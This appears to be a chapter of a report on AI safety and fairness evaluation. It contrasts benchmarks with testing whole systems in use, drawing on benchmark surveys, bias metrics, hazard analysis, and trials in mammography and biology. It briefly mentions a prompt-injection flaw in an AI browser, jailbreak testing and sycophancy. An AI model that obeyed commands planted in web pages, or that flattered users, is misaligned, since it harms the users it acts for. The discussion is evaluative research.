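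### Few tests in common

Even thorough cards are hard to compare if each developer chooses its own tests. According to a count by Röttger and others, cited in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024.

Kaiyom and colleagues checked 24 prominent models against five well-known safety benchmarks. Developers or the benchmarks' creators had published a full and current result for only 17 of the 120 model-benchmark pairs, and sixteen models had none. The researchers produced results for all 120 pairs themselves, so evidently the main obstacle was not that the tests couldn't be run.

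The most recent comparison, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, found a similar gap. It covered seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their developers had reported results for 36 of the 63 pairings of a model with a capability benchmark, but for only 5 of the 63 pairings with a benchmark of safety, fairness or a related property. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the latter benchmarks.

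Stanford HAI notes that the leading developers test their models internally, so an empty cell does not mean a model went untested, but they seldom use common benchmarks that would let outsiders compare results. It also points out that a fairness metric suited to a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis, which is a good reason for some of the gaps. That reason is weaker for jailbreak resistance, which matters in nearly every product.

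*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader measure of openness, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some indicators, made others harder to satisfy and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. An outsider doing a system-level evaluation would most need the information about use.

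### Products built on somebody else's model

Many companies sell products that run on a model they did not train. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It looked for public information about each agent on eight safety topics, such as internal tests and protective measures, and found none for 135 of the 240 entries.

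| What developers disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all made by companies that also train the underlying models. Agents for businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and gave each company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Some of the others have probably done tests they keep private.

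A model card for the underlying model is a poor substitute for a safety evaluation of the whole system. For example, Perplexity's Comet browser can act on a user's behalf without stopping for approval. In 2025, security researchers found that an attacker could give it commands through text on a web page. The danger came from connecting a model to both untrusted web pages and a user's accounts. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet that covered this combination.

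Sometimes no single company can examine the whole agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build their own agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. An outside firm had tested the platform's security, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Developers advertise 11 of the 30 agents for automating business functions, including human resources. An employer who builds a résumé screener on such a platform may be the first able to test it as a whole, and may have very little published evidence to start from.

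## What fairness and safety benchmarks measure

An employer in that position might look for a benchmark that tests the property it cares about. Researchers now publish many fairness and safety benchmarks, so a shortage of tests is no longer the main problem. Whether more benchmarks would address the critique depends on what their scores measure.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

In January 2026, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. As part of the review, they combined benchmark scores with real chatbot queries to estimate expected harm.

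| Kind of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and understood | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
| Recognised but poorly understood | A program that keeps altering prompts until one gets through | 33 |
| Understood, but seldom treated as a safety risk | Data unlike the model's training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Several models interacting, to see what emerges | 2 |

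The first row makes up 81% of the total. Some of this imbalance comes from the format. In 89% of the benchmarks, the test data are fixed in advance, and researchers cannot write test questions about failures they have not thought of. But the second row shows that a few researchers do search for failures they did not list beforehand.

Most of the scores also don't reflect how severe the failures are. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. If one chatbot tells five offensive jokes in 100 attempts and another gives five sets of instructions for making a poison, both score 95%. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those have a scale justified by earlier research, industry standards or policies on the use of AI. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated justification.

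Even a finer scale can be hard to interpret. We can interpret a thermometer reading because scientists tied the scale to fixed points, such as the freezing point of water. Few people have linked toxicity scores to what happens to users, so a model that scores half as high as another may not do half as much harm.

### Ten recommendations

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, three of them about coverage. Benchmark developers should list the risks they leave out, as 34% already do. They should look for unforeseen failures, using automated searches and help from outsiders. They should also treat familiar machine learning problems, such as test questions that leak into the training data, as safety problems.

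Three more recommendations concern the size of a risk. Authors should describe a failure rate as an observed frequency, not a probability, and adjust it for how often the situation arises in real use. They should take severity scales from established sources, much as trauma doctors grade injuries on a standard scale. They should also report their uncertainty and add a safety margin. For example, if a model refuses 89 of 100 harmful requests, its refusal rate on similar requests could plausibly be between 81% and 94%.

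The last four are meant to connect scores to the real world. Authors should define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects, and they should record the exact versions of the model, prompts and judge. They should also draw test cases from real use and keep revising the benchmark with the people it concerns.

Some of this advice conflicts. Scores from a benchmark that changes every few months aren't comparable unless someone retests the older models on each new version. Yu and colleagues also concede that some research groups lack the resources for the more thorough methods.

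They apply the advice to AIR 2024, the benchmark they used for their estimates. It does well on definitions because its categories of harm come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its judge, a language model, agreed closely with human raters (a kappa of 0.86). But it reports refusal rates without a margin of error, and it tests each question separately, so it cannot detect a user gradually manipulating a model over a long conversation.

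### Three layers of evaluation

A benchmark could follow all ten recommendations and still involve no users. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the setting in which a system is used, and illustrates them with misinformation.

| Layer | Question about misinformation | The same for a résumé screener |
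|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model produce false statements? | Does it score matched résumés differently? |
| Human interaction | Do the people who use it believe them? | Do recruiters follow its scores? |
| Systemic impact | Does trust in shared sources of information change? | Do the same people get rejected everywhere? |

The capability layer covers model-level evaluation and tests of training data and filters. The other two layers come closer to system-level evaluation, although the human interaction layer includes experiments in which volunteers have nothing at stake. Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers, and evaluators can work on all three at once. They call capability tests "critical, but insufficient" because these tests can give early warning of a harm but cannot establish whether it will occur.

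They then collected every evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023, and found few in the upper two layers. Even the lowest layer had gaps. Of 83 evaluations of stereotypes, toxicity and the misrepresentation of groups, 60 dealt only with text, and 14 covered the link between occupations and two genders. Four evaluations tested audio and none tested video. A follow-up paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), again found that most safety evaluations concentrated on the model and left out its setting.

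These surveys are now dated. In a newer count, Yu and colleagues did not use the three layers, but they found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) consist of isolated, single exchanges with a model. All 143 belong to the capability layer, because nobody in such a test can misread an answer or ask a second question. The capability layer's full share is probably higher, because longer conversations can also be scripted. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that tests with several turns were scarce, and that most of them assumed a user who was trying to make the model misbehave.

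The two counts are not evidence of a trend, because Weidinger and colleagues included studies of users as well as benchmarks, and a review limited to benchmarks would miss most studies of users.

### Whether bias in word lists predicts bias in use

Capability tests might be enough if their scores predicted later outcomes. Researchers have checked this most often for bias, starting with the word embeddings that language software used before today's large models. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists.

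The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, measures bias in these numbers. For a word $w$, a list of male words $A$ and a list of female words $B$, it calculates

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

where the cosine is higher for more similar words. It then adds up $s$ for one set of words, such as those about careers, and subtracts the total for another, such as those about family. If "salary" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.3 to the female words, its $s$ is 0.2. If "wedding" has 0.2 and 0.5, its $s$ is −0.3. With only these two words, the result is 0.5, which means that the embedding links men with careers and women with family.

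WEAT is an intrinsic metric because it requires only the embedding. An extrinsic metric measures bias in an application built with the embedding. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers who reduced intrinsic bias generally assumed that extrinsic bias would fall too, and wrote that they knew of no study that had confirmed this.

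The researchers trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then used each embedding to build an application that either worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution) or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Finally, they compared errors across groups, such as errors in detecting hate speech aimed at men and at women.

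Across hundreds of models, no relationship between WEAT and bias in the application held in every setting. For coreference, they had a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings came from word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with one measure of bias if the researchers had altered the finished embeddings, and negatively if they had altered the training text.

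Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two metrics had been measuring different biases. One of the original word lists covered men, women, mathematics and art, while the coreference test covered jobs. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 versions of each embedding and added word lists drawn from the applications' test data. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and bias in the application.

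| Word lists | Coreference | Hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Matched to the application | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

Matching the lists raised the correlation from almost zero to very strong for coreference, but changed it little for hate speech, possibly because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so links between single words are less informative. Even for coreference, an application built on an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could have a clear gender gap.

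*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar result for language models. An intrinsic score correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers measured both on the same dataset. When they calculated the score on another dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in that bias.

The original paper's title is therefore too strong, since intrinsic scores can predict bias in an application. But they did so reliably only when fitted to that application, and even fitted scores failed for hate speech. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot fit the scores in advance, because they do not know what customers will build.

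### Bedtime stories

Newer bias benchmarks test what a model writes or how it answers, but often with questions that few people would ask. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compares such "trick tests" with more realistic tasks. In one trick test, a model completes a sentence that begins "accountant is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words. In another, the model reads that a physician hired a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and must identify who was overwhelmed.

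Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM on 40 occupations. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short texts for people learning English. The researchers counted pronouns to determine whether each text was about a male or female person.

They used three measures. For each of $n$ occupations, let $d$ be the share of texts with a male character minus the share with a female one. Two of the measures are then

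$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_n|}{n} \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}$$

and zero is the best score on both. If 90% of a model's engineers are boys and 90% of its nurses are girls, its skew is zero because the two differences cancel out, but its neutrality score is 0.8. The third measure compares how often the texts follow and contradict the stereotype for each job.

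Of the three Llama sizes, the middle one had the least bias on all three trick tests. On realistic tasks, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a more realistic benchmark would not solve the problem on its own. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped user profiles. The study covered one kind of bias in seven models that are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from real users. It measured only what the models wrote, not how the stories affected children.

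### Surnames and decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared what models associate with a name with how they treat the person. It used Chilean surnames, some associated with wealthy families. Given only a surname, eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points among possible schools and universities for that person. All eight gave more points to high-status options for the elite surnames than for common ones, although for one model the gap could have been due to chance. The gap ranged from 6 points to 62 and was largest for Gemini.

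The models then assessed 192 invented people for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the names changed between versions of the same application. Five models, including Gemini, gave elite and common surnames practically equal scores, differing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less certain, but none gave elite names clearly and substantially higher scores.

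Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The models also showed little unequal treatment to predict. The result for Gemini is firmer. It had the strongest association but treated the two groups almost alike, so an auditor who ran only the association test would have wrongly flagged it for unequal treatment.

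The same auditor would have missed that Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to applicants with a visible name than to anonymous ones, whichever group the surname came from.

### How much of a safety score is capability

A model may also do well on a safety benchmark simply because it is better at most things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They began with a table of results for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weights $w_j$ for which the models' weighted totals differ the most. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled result of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, then

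$$\text{Capability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table because models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With five models, swapping the top two in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

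| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using the facts given and not a stereotype | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
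| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By this standard, the benchmarks in the top four rows are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues found the same for about half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

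A developer can therefore expect a bigger model to score higher on these benchmarks without any work on safety, and can advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting accuracy on BBQ's clear questions as a safety result, although the benchmark's designers included those questions mainly for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

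But the improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions will mislead fewer people, whatever the reason, and correlated properties can each be worth measuring. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models do, and conclude that safety researchers should work on properties that will not, such as sycophancy.

The correlations also depend on which models were compared. Those tested ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that size, so differences in capability are likely to outweigh other differences between them. Among today's leading models, which are much closer in ability, the same benchmark might reveal differences that capability does not explain.

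Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation close to zero.

The choice of formula can decide the matter. Researchers often measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with the Brier score. For a model that is right on a share $P$ of the answers it gives with confidence $c$, one version of the score splits into

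$$E\big[(P - c)^2\big] + E\big[P(1-P)\big]$$

where lower is better and only the left-hand part measures calibration. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the left-hand part alone had one of 0.20.

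*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the older idea in psychology that scores on tests of the same property should correlate, and that the correlations should also distinguish one property from another. Ren and colleagues mainly checked the second condition, whether safety benchmarks differ from capability tests. The first condition requires, for instance, that a benchmark of honesty correlate with other benchmarks of honesty. The paper describes the latent factor model as the simplest way to express this idea mathematically. The model treats each score as the sum of a shared, unobserved ability and the quirks and errors of the particular test.

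### Benchmarks in general

Weak construct validity is not peculiar to fairness and safety. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds from six leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Among their findings:

- 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Harmlessness is one such concept.
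- 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

The review makes eight recommendations, one of which is to measure only the intended property. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model may get the format wrong even when its answer is correct. A safety benchmark with this requirement could rate a model as dangerous because of formatting errors. Another recommendation is to choose questions that represent the whole task. Questions from an exam without calculators, for example, use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's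 results on them may not carry over to harder arithmetic.

### What an imperfect test is good for

Defenders of standard tests can accept all of this and still argue that an imperfect test is far better than none. Yu and colleagues agree that benchmarks can reveal vulnerabilities. If a chatbot answers a test question by explaining how to make a poison, its developer has found a real failure and can start to fix it, even if the benchmark defines safety vaguely.

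Passing a safety benchmark is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still fail on as many as 1% of similar requests, and it could fail more often on other kinds.

The reply is most convincing when the failure in the test is itself the dangerous act, as with the poison. An association between a surname and an expensive school may not lead to harm, as Gemini's near-equal decisions show.

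Standard tests also let outsiders compare models, which is useful only if the comparison carries over to the intended use. Lum and colleagues found that choosing the least biased model by a trick test worked no better than choosing at random. Comparisons from a jailbreak benchmark may well carry over better to chatbots, since people do try to jailbreak them.

More benchmarks could do harm if developers treat a good fairness score as the goal. Weerts and colleagues warn that training a model to satisfy a fairness metric does not guarantee fair outcomes, because unfairness can also come from the choice of problem or the data. Some metrics also assume that the existing labels are correct. If an employer's past recruiters marked many qualified women as unqualified, a model that reproduced all the recruiters' labels would have no measured errors for either sex. It would pass a test of equal error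 rates even though it rejected qualified women.

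## Ways to test whole systems in use

An employer has to study its own hiring process to learn whether its recruiters trust a screening tool too much, or whether a filter removes good applicants before anyone sees them. A benchmark cannot measure either of these. Safety engineers, doctors and government agencies have worked out several ways to study whole systems in use, one of which needs no results from real use.

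### Finding hazards before they do harm

An employer can start with hazard analysis, which requires only knowledge of how the process works, gathered from interviews and documents. One well-known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that, unlike older methods, STPA looks for unsafe interactions as well as failures of single components. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps, which the employer can apply to the hiring tool.

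The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes they want to prevent. For example, a qualified person might miss a fair chance at a job, or a rejected applicant might be unable to get a mistake corrected. They then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the process rejecting a qualified applicant before anyone reads the application.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller gets. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program.

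| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model and the filter, through updates | Error logs and customers' complaints |
| Hiring manager | The recruiters, through targets | How quickly they fill vacancies |
| Recruiter | Who gets an interview | A ranked list of applicants who passed the filter |
| Filter | Which applications reach the recruiter | None |

Nobody in this table regularly learns anything about the applicants the filter removed. The vendor might hear a complaint, but few of those applicants will know enough to make one.

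The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The recruiter never checks the removed applications |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The filter removes a qualified parent for a gap in employment |
| It comes too early or too late | The recruiter restores an application after the interviews are over |
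| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The manager keeps last year's passing score after the job has changed |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. A recruiter might never check the removed applications because the screen shows only the applicants who passed, or because the manager expects each recruiter to get through 200 applications a day. The recruiter might believe that the filter removes only incomplete applications, which was true until the vendor's last update. In each case the filter works as specified and the recruiter meets the target, so testing them separately would reveal no fault.

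The analysis produces a list of requirements. For example, the screen should show how many applicants the filter removed and why, recruiters should read 20 removed applications a week, and the vendor should announce every change to the filter. The analysis does not estimate how often qualified applicants are rejected.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems and had to adapt it, partly because a program can turn from an aid into a controller without any change to its code. One of the systems warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital requires doctors to use the warnings, the system constrains their decisions, even though it is officially only an aid. If recruiters had to justify every departure from a ranking, it would control them in the same way.

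### A welfare office in the Netherlands

Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola uses rules that people wrote from the law, not machine learning, but a caseworker can rely on its recommendation much as a recruiter relies on a score. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups corrected and extended a map of the system. The researchers then used the maps to analyse the system's hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

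In one scenario, Avola uses out-of-date records and recommends refusing an eligible person. The caseworker is supposed to catch the error but may assume that a program that applies the law must be right. The person's complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody adds up complaints across cases, the developer never learns that the error keeps happening.

In its public register of algorithms, the city emphasises that caseworkers make the final decision, but it does not describe the conditions they work under or how it handles complaints. When asked about error rates in an internal assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, the city answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

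The study found plausible routes to harm but no evidence that anyone had wrongly lost benefits. It also depended on who took part, and neither caseworkers nor people applying for benefits did. One ombudsman said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

Even specialists struggle to make a hazard list reasonably complete. SERC (2025), an American research centre for systems engineering, found that starting from a blank page was very difficult and slow for experts in both AI and the field of use. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that developers seldom analyse hazards in advance, and this difficulty may help explain why. It proposes letting language models do part of an STPA, with people checking the critical steps. This would probably save time, but reviewers can spot a wrong entry more easily than a missing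 one.

### Comparing groups on the employer's own data

If the hazard analysis identifies the filter as a possible problem, the employer can check it with a disaggregated evaluation of real applications. Using records of each applicant's group and the decision at each stage, the employer calculates the share of each group that passes each stage. In the earlier hiring example, this would show that the gap between men and women first appears at the filter.

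The necessary data often do not exist. Holstein and colleagues interviewed product teams for their 2019 study and found that many had demographic information only for groups of users, not for individuals. Teams also struggled to anticipate which groups to compare.

Small groups cause another problem. If a tool rejects a share $p$ of the $n$ qualified applicants in a group, the margin of error is about

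$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a rejection rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for 400 applicants and 12 points for 40. An employer with only 40 qualified disabled applicants could therefore miss a large gap in rejection rates, or see one that is due to chance.

The employer also has to know which applicants were qualified, but like a bank that refuses a loan, it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Recruiters could judge a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores, although their judgements may be biased too.

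### Watching people use the tool

Researchers can use an interaction study to investigate why recruiters choose as they do, which group rates do not explain. They give people a task, vary what the tool shows them, and record the results. An employer might ask 60 recruiters to assess the same applications, show half the recruiters the tool's ranking, and place some strong applicants near the bottom of it. If the recruiters who see the ranking overlook those applicants more often than the others do, they are relying on it too much.

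*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* recommends measuring what people think and feel, what they do, and the quality of what they produce with the model. In hiring, recruiters' actions matter most, since a recruiter can distrust a ranking and still follow it.

Such studies can be artificial, because the recruiters know that nobody will lose a job. Records of real conversations with a chatbot avoid this problem and are plentiful enough to contain rare events. But these records raise privacy concerns, companies seldom share them, and researchers cannot easily use them to show that the model caused a change in the user. Some researchers have both analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and repeatedly surveyed users about their emotional wellbeing.

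### The mammography trial

A randomised trial can show whether a tool affects outcomes in real use. Chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the tool.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

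The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which a screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got no false alarm) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

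The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44.2% less reading to do. In each group, about 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers showed what they had set out to show, that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

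The rise in sensitivity needs some care as well. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared after the two years, and some might never have done any harm. Finding a slow-growing cancer raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the woman.

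This is a system-level result because the trial compared what later happened to women under two ways of organising screening. It tested the program together with the radiologists and the rule that sent most mammograms to only one of them. A test on old mammograms could measure how well the program's scores match known cancers, but not whether radiologists read less carefully after seeing a low score.

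The same kind of AI program can have different effects depending on its role in screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by about 4%. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, one radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI, and detection was 13.8% higher with AI. In MASAI, detection rose by 29%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the three results but advises against using the average, because the studies addressed different questions.

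Researchers can also break down trial results by subgroup. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. AI helped this group, but screening still missed a larger share of their cancers than average.

### The biology trial

Leading language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which raises the concern that the models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled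 the production of a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. On one of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference could be due to chance. The group with models also generally got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

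A score on biology questions doesn't show how much a model helps people beyond what they could do with a search engine. The trial makes that comparison, and it also shows what can go wrong when people use models for laboratory work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

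The models may still have given dangerous help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its participants were mostly undergraduates, not determined attackers, and today's models are much stronger than those tested. The developers had also switched off the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial did not test the products the public uses.

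### Audits and monitoring

Tools often stay in use after a trial ends. An audit examines a system in use at a particular time. An outside auditor can submit matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or record who sees a job advertisement, as Lambrecht and Tucker did. An auditor with inside access can examine decisions, complaints and test results. Both kinds of audit can provide evidence of unequal treatment or a missing safeguard.

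Audits often fail for lack of access. In the Dutch city, the ombudsman can investigate and the city has to cooperate, but civil society groups have no such authority and may have to file freedom-of-information requests. The city discloses in its register that it has assessed Avola's risks, but not what it found. City staff let de Troya and colleagues read the assessment of fundamental rights. It mentions "legal tests" before release but does not describe them, so an auditor who obtained the document could still be unable to check the system.

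Monitoring repeats the measurement for as long as the system is in use. An employer could calculate its interview rates by group every month, read a sample of rejected applications, and investigate whenever the gap between groups exceeds a limit set in advance. It should also record every update to the model so it can trace sudden changes in the rates to their cause.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises results from the routine use of AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same number of women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The women were not randomly assigned to screening with AI, so differences between the women, the radiologists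 or the years could explain part of the improvement. But the detection results agree with those of the Swedish trial, which was less than a quarter the size of the German study.

Monitoring works only if someone counts the failures. Radiologists eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed, because the women they screened fall ill, but a recruiter may never find out that a hiring tool rejected a good applicant.

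### Three kinds of test in the ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined three levels of testing in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Model tests check an application's abilities with a fixed list of prompts, red-teamers try to make the application break its rules, and field testers use it much as they would in ordinary life.

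Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, and plan trips. These stood in for more serious matters, so a plot spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

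In *Branching Out* (2025), Greenberg, Hall and colleagues explain how the pilot combined the results. Fifty-one red-teamers and 19 field testers filled in questionnaires, annotators judged the conversations, and the researchers converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. An application's overall score is the worst of its three results, so a good result at one level cannot cancel a bad one at another. NIST (2025) published these examples:

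| Application | Model tests | Red-teaming | Field tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

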